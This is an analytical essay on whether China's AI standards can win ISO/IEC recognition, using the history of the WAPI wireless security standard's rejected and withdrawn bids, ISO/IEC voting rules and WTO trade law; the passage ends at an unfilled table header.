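# Can China's AI standards win recognition through ISO and IEC? The WAPI precedent examined

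## The standards bodies and the argument from WAPI

WAPI (WLAN Authentication and Privacy Infrastructure) is a Chinese security method for wireless local networks. China made it compulsory at home in 2003, then asked the standards organisations ISO and IEC to accept it as an International Standard. Their member countries voted it down in 2006, and China withdrew a second attempt in 2011. China has since begun a far larger programme of standards for artificial intelligence, and the committee at its centre wants some of them to become international standards too. WAPI is the obvious precedent, and a discouraging one for Beijing, but its relevance to AI depends on why WAPI lost and whether the same reasons apply.

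### Who votes on an International Standard

The entry *standard* (2013) in Electropedia, the IEC's online vocabulary, defines a standard as a "document, established by consensus and approved by a recognized body", with rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. A standard may specify the messages a laptop uses to join a wireless network, or the steps a company should take to find risks in an AI system. Following a standard is voluntary unless a law or a contract makes it compulsory. International Standards still matter a good deal because the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (the TBT Agreement) gives them a special status in trade law.

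ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, works in nearly every field. IEC, the International Electrotechnical Commission, works in electrical and electronic technology. Their work overlapped in computing, so in 1987 they set up a joint committee, JTC 1. The draft *JTC 1 Business Plan 2025* (2025) describes the committee as the place in ISO and IEC for information technology standards that apply across domains. Its subcommittees include SC 6 for telecommunications, which handled WAPI, and SC 42 for artificial intelligence.

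ISO has one member organisation per country. According to its membership page, there are 173 members, and companies and individuals cannot join. Only full members may vote. IEC likewise has one national committee per country. Members of both are commonly called "national bodies". The national body for the United States is the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), and China's is the Standardization Administration of China (SAC).

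The *ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1*, whose current edition came into force on 5 October 2026, sets out the procedures. JTC 1 and its subcommittees follow the rule of one country, one vote (ISO/IEC, 2026), so China's vote counts the same as Ireland's. A country with separate members in ISO and IEC may send only one delegation.

A national body can join each committee as a P-member (participating) or an O-member (observing). A P-member must vote on proposals for new work, on drafts sent out for enquiry and on final drafts, and must contribute to meetings. An O-member receives the documents and may comment. A P-member that misses a required ballot gets a reminder, and if it does not answer satisfactorily within four weeks, it becomes an O-member. Abstaining satisfies the duty to vote, and ISO and IEC encourage a national body to abstain when it has no national consensus or no expert input. Abstentions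 do not count in the result, so the countries that vote for or against decide the ballot, however few they are.

All national bodies may vote on enquiry drafts and final drafts of International Standards, even if they have never joined the committee concerned. A country can therefore influence the outcome on an AI standard without having attended a meeting of SC 42.

Companies take part at a lower level, in the working groups that do most of the drafting. P-members appoint experts to these groups, many of them company employees. Under the Directives these experts act in a personal capacity, and a convenor leads the group towards consensus before its draft goes to the committee. An engineer from Huawei or Microsoft can therefore write much of a standard, but neither company can vote on it.

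### Standards bodies and types of standard in China

SAC belongs to the State Administration for Market Regulation. It manages national standards and casts China's vote in ISO and IEC. Numbered committees do the technical work, and two of them matter most for AI.

TC28 is the national committee for information technology, and its subcommittee 42 writes national AI standards. The China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), a research institute under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), runs the subcommittee's secretariat. Fan Kefeng is both a vice president of CESI and secretary general of TC28, according to SESEC's *Report on SAC/SC42 Plenary Meeting 2025* (2025). SESEC, the Seconded European Standardisation Expert in China, is a project funded by the European Commission, the EFTA secretariat and the European standards organisations to follow Chinese standards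 work. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity, writes security standards, including those that providers of generative AI services use to meet the internet regulator's rules.

MIIT has also had its own AI committee, MIIT/TC01, since about the end of 2024. The committee writes standards for the ministry's industries and had more than 800 member organisations a year later. SESEC thought it might compete with the AI subcommittee of TC28.

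TC28's subcommittee 42 has the same number as the international SC 42, which it mirrors by following the same subjects and preparing Chinese positions on them. Its full label is SAC/TC28/SC42, but Chinese and European writers often shorten this to "SC42", which makes the two committees easy to confuse. When SESEC wrote in July 2025 that SC42 had 27 working groups and 602 enterprise members, it meant the Chinese committee. The international SC 42, which JTC 1 created in 2017, has five working groups of its own, some that it shares with other committees, and no enterprise members. ISO lists ANSI as its secretariat and Wael Diab as its chair until the end of 2027, and ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024) lists the United States as Diab's country of origin. It is clearer to use "SC 42" only for the international committee and to call the other "China's mirror committee".

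Chinese standards come in five tiers: national, industry (which SESEC calls "sector"), local, association and enterprise. Article 2 of the *Standardization Law of the People's Republic of China*, last revised by the National People's Congress Standing Committee (2017), divides national standards into mandatory and recommended ones. The Chinese text of the article requires compliance with mandatory standards, while the state only encourages the use of recommended ones. SESEC's *Chinese Standardization* notes that all standards other than mandatory national ones are voluntary.

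A prefix shows which kind of national document one is looking at. Standards Portal's *PRC Standards System* gives the code:

- **GB** marks a compulsory standard. In its notice No. 41 of 2026 the Standardization Administration of China ordered work on 29 of these, and the first on the list sets basic security requirements for applications of AI agents.
- **GB/T** marks a voluntary standard. GB/T 45288, for instance, has three parts on large AI models, covering general requirements, test methods and the maturity of a provider's service.
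- **GB/Z** marks technical guidance, which is weaker than a standard. In announcement No. 19 of 2026 the Standardization Administration of China approved 16 such documents, beginning with a framework for grading how intelligent an AI device is.

The prefix on a Chinese AI document shows its current legal force but is a poor guide to its future status. SESEC compares GB/Z documents to the technical specifications and technical reports that ISO and IEC publish alongside their full standards, and notes that a new registration system has made them quicker to start. That makes them convenient first drafts in a field that changes as fast as AI. At the mirror committee's meetings in December 2025, experts said that the guidance on agents and on device grading might later become voluntary or even compulsory standards, according to SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025).

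### The size of China's AI standards programme

The main governing document is MIIT's *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024), which the ministry issued with the internet regulator, the state planning commission and SAC. Its targets for 2026 were for China to formulate more than 50 new national and industry standards for AI and to take part in formulating at least 20 international ones. Taking part is a modest demand, since a country can do it by sending experts to a project that someone else leads.

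The guidelines also divide the field into seven parts: general matters such as terminology; supporting technology (data, chips, computing centres); key techniques such as large models and agents; products and services; the use of AI in manufacturing; its use in other industries such as finance and health care; and safety and governance.

Two bodies fill in this map: the mirror committee and the National AI Standardization General Group, a coordinating body that, as SESEC's *SAC/TC28/SC42 AI Standards Week in 2025* notes, dates from 2018. By July 2025 they had identified 280 standards for the national system. By December the total was 344:

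| | July 2025 | December 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| National standards | 83 | 136 | 53 |
| Sector standards | 197 | 208 | 11 |
| Total | 280 | 344 | 64 |

SESEC, the source of these figures, calls them planned standards, but many had already been published. At the July 2025 plenary, Fan Kefeng reported that China had published 83 national and 53 sector standards on AI. The July plan also lists 83 national standards, so it seems that about half of the 280 already existed and that nearly all the rest were sector standards. Most of the growth since then has been in national standards. The two bodies added 64 items in six months, more than the guidelines' entire domestic target, although a listed item may be years from publication.

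Other counts do not match these well. In August 2026 an MIIT official said China had formulated nearly 200 "key" AI standards, according to Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026), but it is unclear which standards count as key. The order of magnitude is reasonably certain, at a few hundred documents, of which perhaps 200 are finished.

Most of these standards are for use inside China, but the mirror committee also has ambitions abroad. Its working group for international matters told the July 2025 plenary that it meant to turn Chinese standards into international ones, and the full committee planned to push for foreign adoption of its AI benchmarks. The WAPI precedent puts these plans in doubt.

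### The argument in three steps

Set out as premises and a conclusion, the argument from WAPI is short.

1. WAPI failed in ISO and IEC because it was compulsory at home, came out of a closed drafting process, arrived as a finished text, conflicted with a standard already in use, and had too few allies.
2. China's AI standards share these features.
3. So China's AI standards will fail in ISO and IEC too.

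The five features in premise 1 differ in kind. Compulsion is a matter of Chinese law, because the 2003 rule was meant to keep wireless equipment without WAPI off the Chinese market. Closed drafting concerns who could take part in the writing and what outsiders could read of the result. The finished text is a matter of procedure. SAC sent WAPI to a vote by the "fast-track" route, which is for outside standards that are already complete, whereas the ordinary course is to propose a project and let experts from several countries draft it together. The conflict was with 802.11i, a security amendment from the engineering association IEEE that most users know as WPA2. Support from allies is measured by how many national bodies voted yes.

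Because the features differ so much, each can be tested separately. A feature of WAPI is a reason to doubt that a Chinese AI standard will win recognition only if that feature reduced support for WAPI and the AI standard shares it.

How the five features combine is a harder problem. Any one of them may be enough to defeat a proposal, in which case an AI standard that shares just one with WAPI is likely to fail. But WAPI's defeat may have required all five, and then a single difference would be enough to break the analogy. The defeat alone is consistent with both possibilities because, according to the argument itself, all five features were present. Better evidence would come from the reasons national bodies gave for their votes, and from other Chinese proposals that had only some of the features.

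Premise 2 also covers hundreds of documents, whereas WAPI was a single protocol. China's AI programme includes definitions of terms, interfaces between chips and software, maturity ratings for companies and a grading scheme for earphones. Some of these texts may closely resemble WAPI and others hardly at all, so their chances of recognition through ISO and IEC may differ.

Finally, the argument rests on the unstated premise that ISO and IEC still make decisions as they did in 2006. Each country still has one vote, but the procedures have changed, most recently this autumn. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026) announced in its second-quarter newsletter that the new edition of the Directives would replace the separate supplement that contained JTC 1's own rules. The fast-track ballot that WAPI lost was one of JTC 1's procedures. A finished Chinese AI standard would now go through the adoption process, which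 replaced the fast track.

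## What happened to WAPI, 2001 to 2012

The WAPI dispute was at first about access to the Chinese market. WAPI reached ISO and IEC only in July 2004, three months after China had agreed to stop enforcing it at home. The fullest account of the early years is Gao's case study *WAPI* (2008), which draws on documents from both sides and interviews with seven Chinese experts, including people at the responsible ministry, Huawei and two telecom operators. The best evidence for the years after 2008 comes from the IEEE's letters and minutes. They are detailed and usually precise about dates, but the IEEE was WAPI's main competitor.

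### A compulsory standard, 2001–2003

In June 2001 the Ministry of Information Industry (MII), the forerunner of today's MIIT, published a plan for Chinese standards in wireless broadband. Wi-Fi was spreading, but its original security method, WEP, was easy to break, and the ministry argued that this was discouraging companies and government offices from using wireless networks. In August it formed the China Broadband Wireless Internet Protocol Standard Group (BWIPS) to write a more secure standard. The group was to have 26 members, including state research institutes and the manufacturers Founder, Huawei and Lenovo, and the ministry appointed two of its own officials as liaisons.

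BWIPS finished its first drafts by the end of 2002. On 12 May 2003 SAC published them as two national standards, GB 15629.11 and GB 15629.1102, with WAPI as their security method. In July the ministry announced that China would accept only WAPI products. On 26 November SAC and the quality inspection authority, AQSIQ, formally ordered a ban on the production, import and sale of wireless network equipment that did not comply. The ban was to take effect on 1 December.

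Foreign companies could not implement WAPI from the standard alone, because the government treated its encryption algorithm as a state secret. The government gave the algorithm to eleven Chinese companies, including Founder, Huawei and Lenovo. A foreign supplier that wanted to sell in China had to obtain WAPI through a manufacturing agreement with one of the eleven. Many of these firms competed with the foreign suppliers, and according to Gao they had no obligation to grant a licence, so they could charge as much as they liked or refuse.

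### American opposition and the agreement of April 2004

Foreign companies asked for more time to study the technology, and the Chinese authorities gave them until 1 June 2004. The opposition organised during those six months.

The IEEE had written to the chairman of SAC and the minister on 23 November 2003, three days before the order. Its official in charge of wireless standards warned that a separate Chinese method would split the market and make equipment more expensive. He conceded that Wi-Fi security needed improvement and offered to build WAPI into 802.11i, which the IEEE was still writing. The IEEE made similar offers for years, but China never accepted them.

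The chief executive of Broadcom, the largest maker of Wi-Fi chips, said in January 2004 that the company might stay out of the Chinese market if selling there required WAPI, because it would risk disclosing its intellectual property. The Wi-Fi Alliance, the industry's trade body, threatened that its members would stop shipping wireless equipment to China after 1 June. Intel negotiated for longer, but a ministry official told Gao that the Chinese side had asked for higher royalties than Intel would pay. On 5 April, Intel announced that it had no plans to sell chips that supported WAPI.

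On 3 March 2004, US Commerce Secretary Donald Evans, Secretary of State Colin Powell and Trade Representative Robert Zoellick signed a joint letter to two Chinese vice premiers, Wu Yi and Zeng Peiyan, objecting to WAPI as a precedent for using standards to block trade. At the end of the month, a group of congressmen asked the president to take the matter to the WTO.

China was also short of WAPI products. Lenovo and a few other manufacturers applied for certification in April 2004, but only Founder obtained it, for a chip, an access point and a laptop. Two ministry officials told Gao that the access points did not work with existing Wi-Fi equipment and cost too much to make. If the order had taken effect in June, Chinese buyers would have had almost nothing to replace Wi-Fi with.

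The two governments settled on 21 April 2004 at the US-China Joint Commission on Commerce and Trade, a standing forum for trade disputes. China promised to suspend the compulsory use of WAPI indefinitely, to revise the standard using comments from Chinese and foreign firms, and to take part in international standards bodies working on wireless encryption. The United States promised to ease export restrictions on some high-technology products and to support China's wish for "market economy status" in the WTO. BWIPS announced the next day that WAPI had not been cancelled and that China would implement it in a new way.

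### WAPI in China after the suspension

The agreement ended the general mandate, but the government kept promoting WAPI by other means. On 30 December 2005 three ministries ordered public bodies to give priority to Chinese wireless technology in their purchasing. In March 2006 the ministry backed a WAPI Alliance of 22 Chinese operators, manufacturers and other institutions. China also signalled that it would license foreign companies directly, but the main international suppliers did not join the alliance.

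Mobile phones were a special case because each model needed official approval before it could go on sale. For several years the ministry did not approve phones with Wi-Fi, and Apple released its first official iPhone in China without it. In 2009 the ministry began to allow Wi-Fi in phones that also supported WAPI, and Apple and Dell both produced such models for China. WAPI was therefore compulsory again for phones with Wi-Fi, three years after ISO and IEC rejected it. The rule put WAPI into many phones, but by most accounts hardly anyone used it to connect to a network.

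### From Orlando to the fast track, 2004–2005

China submitted WAPI to ISO and IEC in July 2004. They already had an international standard for wireless networks, ISO/IEC 8802-11, which they had adopted from the IEEE's 802.11. WAPI and 802.11i were rival proposals to amend the security of ISO/IEC 8802-11.

In June 2004 ANSI, the US national body, presented a report on WAPI at a Chinese-American telecommunications summit in Chicago. A group of US electronics and telecom companies had drafted the report, which criticised China's closed process for developing the standard and the threat to foreign firms' intellectual property. SAC responded by promising to open its procedures to more competition and to more cooperation with foreign firms.

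The committee first considered both proposals in Orlando, Florida, in November 2004. China had named five wireless experts to attend, but three could not get US visas. SAC accused the US government of conspiring with the IEEE to favour 802.11i. At SAC's request, the committee agreed to hold a special session later so that technical experts could discuss the two proposals properly.

In January 2005, the IEEE's 802.11 working group, which writes the Wi-Fi standards, had one team drafting an answer to China's criticisms of 802.11i, according to minutes of a call that month (IEEE 802.11, 2005). Another team was trying to find out what China wanted and how the working group might accommodate it.

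The special session took place in February 2005 in Sulzbach, near Frankfurt, and went worse than Orlando. According to Gao, the organisers removed WAPI from the agenda on procedural grounds. The trade magazine InformationWeek reported that ISO had moved the proposal to a slower track. On 23 February the Chinese delegation announced that it would leave. Liu (2005), in *ISO meeting fails to back WAPI standard*, reported that the delegation cited unfair treatment. SAC then accused ISO of favouring 802.11i.

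The protest had some effect. At another meeting on 17 May 2005, again held at SAC's request, participants agreed that ISO and IEC should evaluate WAPI alongside 802.11i. In August, experts from BWIPS and the IEEE met in Beijing to try to combine the two methods, but failed. BWIPS later complained that the IEEE side had been condescending. Bob O'Hara of Cisco forwarded a Chinese document dated 25 August to the IEEE's local-network committee, with a note that the Chinese delegation intended to go ahead with a fast-track ballot.

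In October both proposals went to a fast-track vote. The refused visas and the lost agenda item had delayed China by about a year, but it now had the equal treatment it had asked for.

### The ballots of 2005–2006

Voting on WAPI ran from 7 October 2005 to 7 March 2006, according to the cover of the draft, ISO's *Specifications for Enhanced Security* (2005). The parallel ballot on 802.11i closed at the same time. Each national body voted on the two proposals separately, so it could formally approve both.

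The IEEE urged countries not to do so. Its 802.11 working group argued in the *Fast Track Executive Summary Letter* (2006) that no single version of ISO/IEC 8802-11 could include both amendments without contradicting one of them. It also told voters that experts from about 30 countries had contributed to 802.11i, and that more than 200 million devices capable of using it were already in service.

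IEEE 802.11's *Proposed general comments for NB's on ISO/IEC JTC1 Fast Track ballot* (2006) provided ready-made objections for national bodies to attach to a vote against WAPI. It used the official comment form, with "XX" in place of the country code. One objection was that WAPI defined its own digital certificate format, a subject that belonged to a different international standard.

WAPI lost heavily. Gao gives the number of countries that voted and the number in favour. Some press reports gave only percentages, and these do not match Gao's counts:

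| | WAPI | 802.11i |
|---|---|---|
| Countries that voted | 30 | 31 |
| Votes in favour | 8 | 24 |
| Share in favour, from these counts | 27% | 77% |
| Share in favour, press reports | 22% | 86% |

A Chinese report by CERNET, the country's education and research network, gives the same 8 and 24 votes in favour, so the disagreement must be in the totals. Abstentions could explain the figure for 802.11i. If three of the 31 countries abstained, 24 of the remaining 28 voted yes, which is 86%. Abstentions cannot explain the figure for WAPI, because excluding them would raise its share above 27%. Both percentages could come from a count of P-members alone, whose votes were tallied separately under the fast-track rules, but Gao does not break down the totals by member type or say how many countries abstained. The outcome is the same with either set of figures.

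National bodies that explained their votes against WAPI gave three main reasons, according to Gao. WAPI's development had been relatively closed. China had not disclosed parts of the technology, including the encryption algorithm, so other countries could not rule out a hidden way to read encrypted traffic. And WAPI appeared to be incompatible with 802.11i and earlier Wi-Fi. China published the algorithm in January 2006, but the ballot had already been open for three months.

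These reasons match two of the features in the argument from WAPI, closed drafting and conflict with an existing standard. They do not include compulsion, and China had suspended its mandate almost two years before the ballot closed. The stated reasons may be incomplete, however, because the IEEE had supplied countries with objections to copy, and a government annoyed by the events of 2003 did not have to mention them on a comment form.

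InformationWeek reported that many members also wanted the two methods harmonised, with 802.11i as the foundation. One comment described elements of WAPI as "potentially valuable additions" to the wireless standard.

### The appeals and the Prague meeting

BWIPS did not accept the ballot as final. It pointed out that ISO's rules still required a meeting to resolve the voters' comments, followed by a review by headquarters. The trade publication Silicon Semiconductor reported that the group would seek redress from ISO. BWIPS also continued to attack 802.11i, calling it immature and full of security holes.

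SAC appealed to ISO in April 2006 and again in May. It accused the IEEE of "unethical activities": organising a conspiracy against WAPI, insulting China, and using intimidation and threats. It wanted the vote overturned, and asked ISO to postpone analysing the result in the meantime. ISO went ahead, and the comment meeting opened in Prague in June. The IEEE repeated that it was willing to work with China to harmonise the two methods. The Chinese delegation declared that the IEEE had manipulated the vote, and walked out for the second time in sixteen months.

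The appeals failed, and ISO and IEC published 802.11i later in 2006 as Amendment 6 to their wireless standard. WAPI had been the draft for Amendment 7. ISO deleted that project on 16 April 2007, according to its catalogue.

China's complaints about fairness vary in strength. The visa refusals were a real handicap at a meeting where experts were supposed to compare two technical designs, but no evidence has emerged that the IEEE was involved in them. The organisers in Frankfurt cited procedural rules, and the meeting in May 2005 gave China the parallel treatment it wanted. The IEEE's own documents show that it lobbied, and Gao reports that some ISO members noticed how intense the lobbying was. China lobbied too, sending a circular to ISO headquarters and some national bodies after the vote, according to CERNET. SAC's more serious charges of threats and intimidation have no comparable support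 in the record.

The IEEE replied that its process was open to everyone and that it had repeatedly invited China to use it. National bodies had also received arguments from both sides for five months and could judge for themselves. It would take a great deal of improper influence to explain a gap of 8 votes to 24.

### The second attempt, 2008–2010

After the defeat, the Chinese side continued discussions with SC 6 and the IEEE. At a meeting in Xi'an it offered several options, including a technical report, which has less standing than an International Standard, and an International Standard separate from ISO/IEC 8802-11. By October 2008 it had chosen the separate standard. In a paper for SC 6's plenary in Montreux, *The Validity of WAPI IS Option* (2008), the Chinese national body explained that the IEEE had attached so many conditions to a technical report that WAPI's future would be unpredictable.

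The paper answered four objections from the IEEE:

- The IEEE regarded itself as the only organisation with enough accumulated knowledge to revise the wireless standard. China replied that the countries in SC 6 had millions of technical experts between them, and that the IEEE could share what it knew.
- A separate standard would become an "orphan" as Wi-Fi moved on. China thought that the two organisations could avoid this by notifying each other of changes.
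- Part of WAPI's authentication method fell outside SC 6's field. China had consulted experts in SC 27, the JTC 1 subcommittee for security, who told it that authentication built into a wireless network was outside theirs.
- WAPI's text might infringe the IEEE's copyright. China replied that it would only refer to the existing international standard, as ISO and IEC policy allowed.

China's closing remarks were less conciliatory. China wrote that it would not adopt 802.11i as a national standard because of "security loopholes and structural weaknesses". It said that WAPI had been used at the Beijing Olympics and had the commitment of all the major Chinese telecom operators, and that anyone who obstructed WAPI again would "hurt again the feeling of China".

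SC 6 circulated the paper to its members for three months of comment, and during 2009 it encouraged China to resubmit. On 29 October 2009 its secretariat notified the IEEE that China had proposed a new project. China now planned a stand-alone document, later numbered ISO/IEC 20011, that would offer an alternative security method for ISO/IEC 8802-11. This time China used the ordinary route instead of the fast track.

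The proposal still rested on the claim that existing Wi-Fi had serious security loopholes. IEEE 802 (2009), the IEEE's committee for local networks, reviewed the evidence in a letter to SC 6. The studies China cited concerned access points with no security, the obsolete WEP, or a transitional method that the industry was phasing out. None described an attack on the mandatory security in 802.11i. The committee again invited China to bring WAPI into the IEEE.

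Accepting that invitation would have let WAPI's competitors decide its fate under their own rules. Proposals in the 802.11 working group needed 75% of the votes, and participants earned a vote by attending several meetings, most of them in the United States. Visas were also still a difficulty. *Minutes of the IEEE P802.11 Full Working Group* (McCann, 2012) records one participant's remark that Chinese members struggled to get them, although another replied that other Asian members travelled quite easily. China had reason to prefer SC 6, where the IEEE could comment but only countries could vote.

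China revised its draft. Yee (2010) recorded in *Minutes of JTC1 ad hoc in Los Angeles in January 2010* that the new version referred to the international standard where the old one had copied IEEE text. It also used a common format for digital certificates and added AES, the encryption algorithm in 802.11i, as an alternative to the Chinese one. These changes addressed several complaints from the first ballot. The IEEE's specialists expected the proposal to pass when voting closed on 4 February 2010, and it did. South Korea, Switzerland, the Czech Republic and Kenya reportedly joined China in supporting the project and offering to work on it, while the United States and the United Kingdom voted against.

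### The comment talks and the withdrawal

After the project was approved, SC 6 had to deal with the comments that countries had made in the ballot before drafting could begin, and this took up the rest of the project. China circulated draft replies in 2010, and IEEE 802 (2010) complained that China had repeated the claim about security loopholes and ignored IEEE 802's letter from the previous year.

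The dispute also spread to other standards. According to slides by IEEE 802, China told SC 6 in August 2010 that two more families of IEEE security standards were seriously flawed, and proposed looking for replacements. Myles (2011), in *Minutes of JTC1 ad hoc in San Francisco in July 11*, noted a concern within the IEEE that a whole line of Chinese standards was following WAPI's path. According to the same minutes, WAPI was still at the proposal stage, with no working draft and no clear process for approving the project. Countries and the IEEE were to discuss the outstanding comments by teleconference, beginning in August, and report to SC 6 in February 2012.

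By November the two sides were closer than they had been for years. The US national body had offered a set of replies to the comments and a revised justification for the project, without the earlier attacks on 802.11i. *Minutes of JTC1 ad hoc in Atlanta in Nov 11* (Myles, 2011) records that the IEEE group agreed on 9 November that such a solution would be acceptable. Nobody was still saying that WAPI should stop. The Swiss national body had also circulated a document suggesting that agreement was possible on some of the US objections. The negotiators had held three teleconferences and planned a fourth and last one for 21 November.

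China then withdrew the project, most probably between 9 and 30 November 2011, judging by IEEE minutes. Accounts of the case date its end to October 2011, November 2011 or February 2012. October is unlikely, because the IEEE was still preparing for the final teleconference on 9 November, unless China had written a letter that SC 6 had not yet passed on. At the working group's closing session on 20 January 2012, McCann recorded that the Chinese national body had removed WAPI from SC 6 in November 2011. February 2012 is the date of SC 6's next meeting, in Guangzhou, where the committee is said to have formally cancelled the project.

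According to some accounts, the effort to make WAPI an international standard had by then lasted eight years. That figure is measured from 2003, when China published the national standard and ordered its use. The application to ISO and IEC came in July 2004, about seven years and four months before the withdrawal.

No public document explains why China withdrew the project. The IEEE did not know either, and in January 2012 its members hoped to learn more in Guangzhou. One theory is that the Chinese government lost patience and ordered the withdrawal, but this is speculation. The comment talks may have broken down after 9 November, since China had long insisted that Wi-Fi was insecure and the compromise would have required it to drop that claim. It is also possible that China no longer needed ISO and IEC approval for WAPI, because the rule on mobile phones had already given it a place in the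 Chinese market. Unlike the first attempt, the second ended with China giving up a project that had passed its only ballot.

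## What counts as international recognition

By the time China withdrew WAPI in 2011, Apple and Dell had made phones that supported it, but it had no standing in ISO or IEC. Several other Chinese technologies appear in International Standards, but there is little sign that they are used outside China. Whether either outcome counts as recognition depends on how the term is defined.

### Four meanings

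A Chinese technology or text can gain recognition in at least four ways:

1. Leadership: ISO or IEC publishes the result of a project that Chinese experts led.
2. Origin: ISO or IEC publishes a text that began as a Chinese national standard.
3. Adoption: other countries make the document a national standard of their own, or cite it in their regulations.
4. Use: companies build the technology into products, and buyers use it.

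China can lead work on an international standard that did not start as a Chinese one. SESEC credits China with leading IEC 62565-5-3:2025, a product specification for nanomaterials in energy storage. The document is part of an existing IEC series and is a "blank detail specification", a template that lists the properties a supplier should state, so its general form was settled before the project began. Chinese experts have also led AI documents in SC 42, which likewise did not necessarily start as Chinese standards.

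Publication does not guarantee adoption either, because an International Standard is a recommendation and governments sometimes depart from it. Wijkström and McDaniels (2013), in *International standards and the WTO TBT Agreement*, describe a Mexican draft rule on glazed pottery that set stricter limits for lead and cadmium than the ISO standards did. The European Union objected that Mexico would no longer accept tests done to the ISO limits. Mexico replied that it wanted a higher level of health protection. A foreign regulator could likewise depart from a Chinese-drafted standard that ISO or IEC had approved.

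Adoption, in turn, can happen without use. Canada made the Chinese cipher SM4 part of a national standard in 2022, as the catalogue entry for CSA Group's *CSA ISO/IEC 18033-3:12 (R2021)/A1:22* (2022) shows. But the standard offers seven other ciphers, so a Canadian company can follow it without using SM4.

The four outcomes can also come in a different order. Adobe's PDF format had already succeeded in the market when ISO based a standard for long-term document storage on it in 2005. Wi-Fi spread worldwide because people bought the equipment, and probably few of them knew that ISO and IEC had adopted an edition of the IEEE standard.

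WAPI did badly by all four measures. Neither attempt led to a publication that other countries could adopt, and it gained few users through the phones sold in China.

The argument from WAPI mainly concerns origin, because China wanted ISO and IEC to accept a standard it had written at home. Origin is also a suitable test for the mirror committee's plan to turn Chinese AI standards into international ones. China could meet MIIT's target of taking part in 20 international AI standards without achieving any of the four outcomes.

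### The legal value of an International Standard

Publication by ISO and IEC gives a standard some value even if nobody uses it, because of two provisions in the TBT Agreement. Both concern "technical regulations", the agreement's term for compulsory product rules.

Article 2.4 requires governments to base product regulations on the relevant international standard, if one exists or is nearly finished. Under Article 2.5, if a regulation follows an international standard and pursues one of the aims the agreement lists, such as safety, the WTO presumes that it is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade. Wijkström and McDaniels, who both worked for the WTO, call this the "safe haven" effect. Another country can still try to rebut the presumption.

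When a standard becomes an International Standard, foreign regulators are supposed to start from a text that the originating country's companies already know, and that country's own regulations become harder to challenge. China lacked this protection when it required WAPI in phones with Wi-Fi. The United States and the European Union asked in the WTO why China had not relied on the international Wi-Fi standard, and China had to argue that the standard alone was not secure enough. If WAPI had also been an International Standard, China could at least have tried to claim the presumption.

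Article 2.4 lets a government reject an international standard that would be ineffective or inappropriate for the government's purpose. In a dispute over meat labels in the United States, a WTO panel found a food standard unsuitable because it assigned an animal's origin to the country of slaughter, while the United States also wanted to tell shoppers where the animal was born and raised. A foreign government could object to a Chinese AI standard on similar grounds, for example if the standard measured risks that the government did not regulate.

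#### The WTO's six principles

The TBT Agreement does not say which organisations produce international standards. The WTO's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health names three bodies, but the TBT Agreement names none. In November 2000 the committee that oversees it adopted six principles for how such standards should come about. The compilation by WTO (2017) reprints them in full:

- Transparency: the standards body announces early that it plans to write a standard, supplies drafts to its members on request, and allows time for written comments, which it takes into account.
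- Openness: membership is open to the relevant bodies of all WTO members, and they can take part at every stage, from the first proposal to the vote.
- Impartiality and consensus: the process does not favour the interests of any supplier, country or region, and tries to reconcile conflicting arguments.
- Effectiveness and relevance: the standard answers real regulatory and market needs without distorting competition. Where possible it specifies performance and leaves the design open.
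- Coherence: international standards bodies avoid duplicating each other's work.
- Development dimension: the process takes account of the difficulties developing countries have in participating, and looks for practical ways to help them.

A national standard can rarely meet these principles by itself. Only Chinese members vote in a Chinese committee, so a standard it writes needs an outside process before other countries can regard it as open and impartial. WAPI was a poor candidate even for such a process, because its drafting was closed and its algorithm was secret.

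The principles were at first only guidance, but they gained legal weight in a 2012 WTO ruling. Mexico had argued that American rules for "dolphin-safe" tuna labels should have used the definition from an international dolphin conservation programme. The WTO's Appellate Body disagreed because new countries could join the programme only by invitation. It held that an international standards body must be open to the relevant bodies of all WTO members and must have "recognized activities in standardization".

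The Appellate Body interpreted recognition broadly. Wide use of a body's standards helps but is not necessary, and a body may qualify after producing a single standard. Participation by many countries and evidence that the body followed the six principles also count in its favour. In the earlier sardines case, the Appellate Body found that a standard can qualify even if its makers did not adopt it by consensus. So if a Chinese standard passed a ballot in ISO and IEC, American objections would not take away its legal status.

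ISO and IEC are the safe choice under these tests, although other bodies can also qualify. Wijkström and McDaniels found that 129 trade concerns raised in the WTO committee up to November 2012 involved international standards. ISO came up in 30% of them, more than any other organisation, and IEC in 12%.

WTO members have long disagreed over whether to name the relevant bodies. Supporters argue that competing standards organisations split markets and let protectionist governments choose whichever text helps justify their rules. Opponents reply that a well-known body's standards are not always suitable, and that a few bodies cannot cover every product. Weiss (2016) sided with the opponents, writing that the 2000 decision makes the process critical, whatever the name of the body. He was writing for ASTM, an American standards organisation outside ISO and IEC that has an obvious interest in that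 reading.

### Why the IEEE wanted the ISO/IEC label

The IEEE faced this uncertainty in 2011, although its standards dominated local networking. The British national body had proposed that SC 6 withdraw ISO and IEC's copies of several IEEE standards because the copies were out of date. The copy of the Ethernet standard dated from 2000 and was based on a 1996 IEEE text. The IEEE's own Ethernet group had asked SC 6 to withdraw it.

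The proposal led the IEEE to consider what the copies were for. Myles recorded the group's answers in the minutes of its Atlanta meeting that November. Members agreed that it was important for IEEE standards to count as "international" and so have the protection of trade treaties. They did not know whether the WTO regarded the standards as international, and they answered "No" when asked whether all countries did. They expected limited technical benefit from sending standards to ISO and IEC, but saw "universal international recognition" as another reason to do it.

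The IEEE therefore planned to submit its new Wi-Fi standard, 802.11-2012. The Ethernet group decided to resume its own submissions on the condition that they received a simple vote for or against, with no changes to the text in response to comments. China had asked for something close to this in 2005, when it sent WAPI to a ballot as a finished document.

Myles did not record which countries refused to treat IEEE standards as international, so the amount of trade at stake is hard to judge. The admission is still good evidence, because the IEEE had no reason to understate its own standing. If the IEEE, which developed the Wi-Fi and Ethernet standards, thought it needed the international label, the developers of a lesser-known Chinese standard have more reason to want it.

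### Chinese technologies in ISO/IEC after 2006

WAPI's defeat did not keep other Chinese technologies out of international standards. *Standards, Stakeholders, and Innovation* (Kennedy and Suttmeier, 2008) already described China's learning curve in international standards organisations as "remarkably steep". Six later cases are worth comparing with WAPI. Two of them, the cipher SM4 and the authentication method TePA, were components of WAPI.

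| Technology | ISO/IEC document | Published | Route | Place in the standard | National adoption abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
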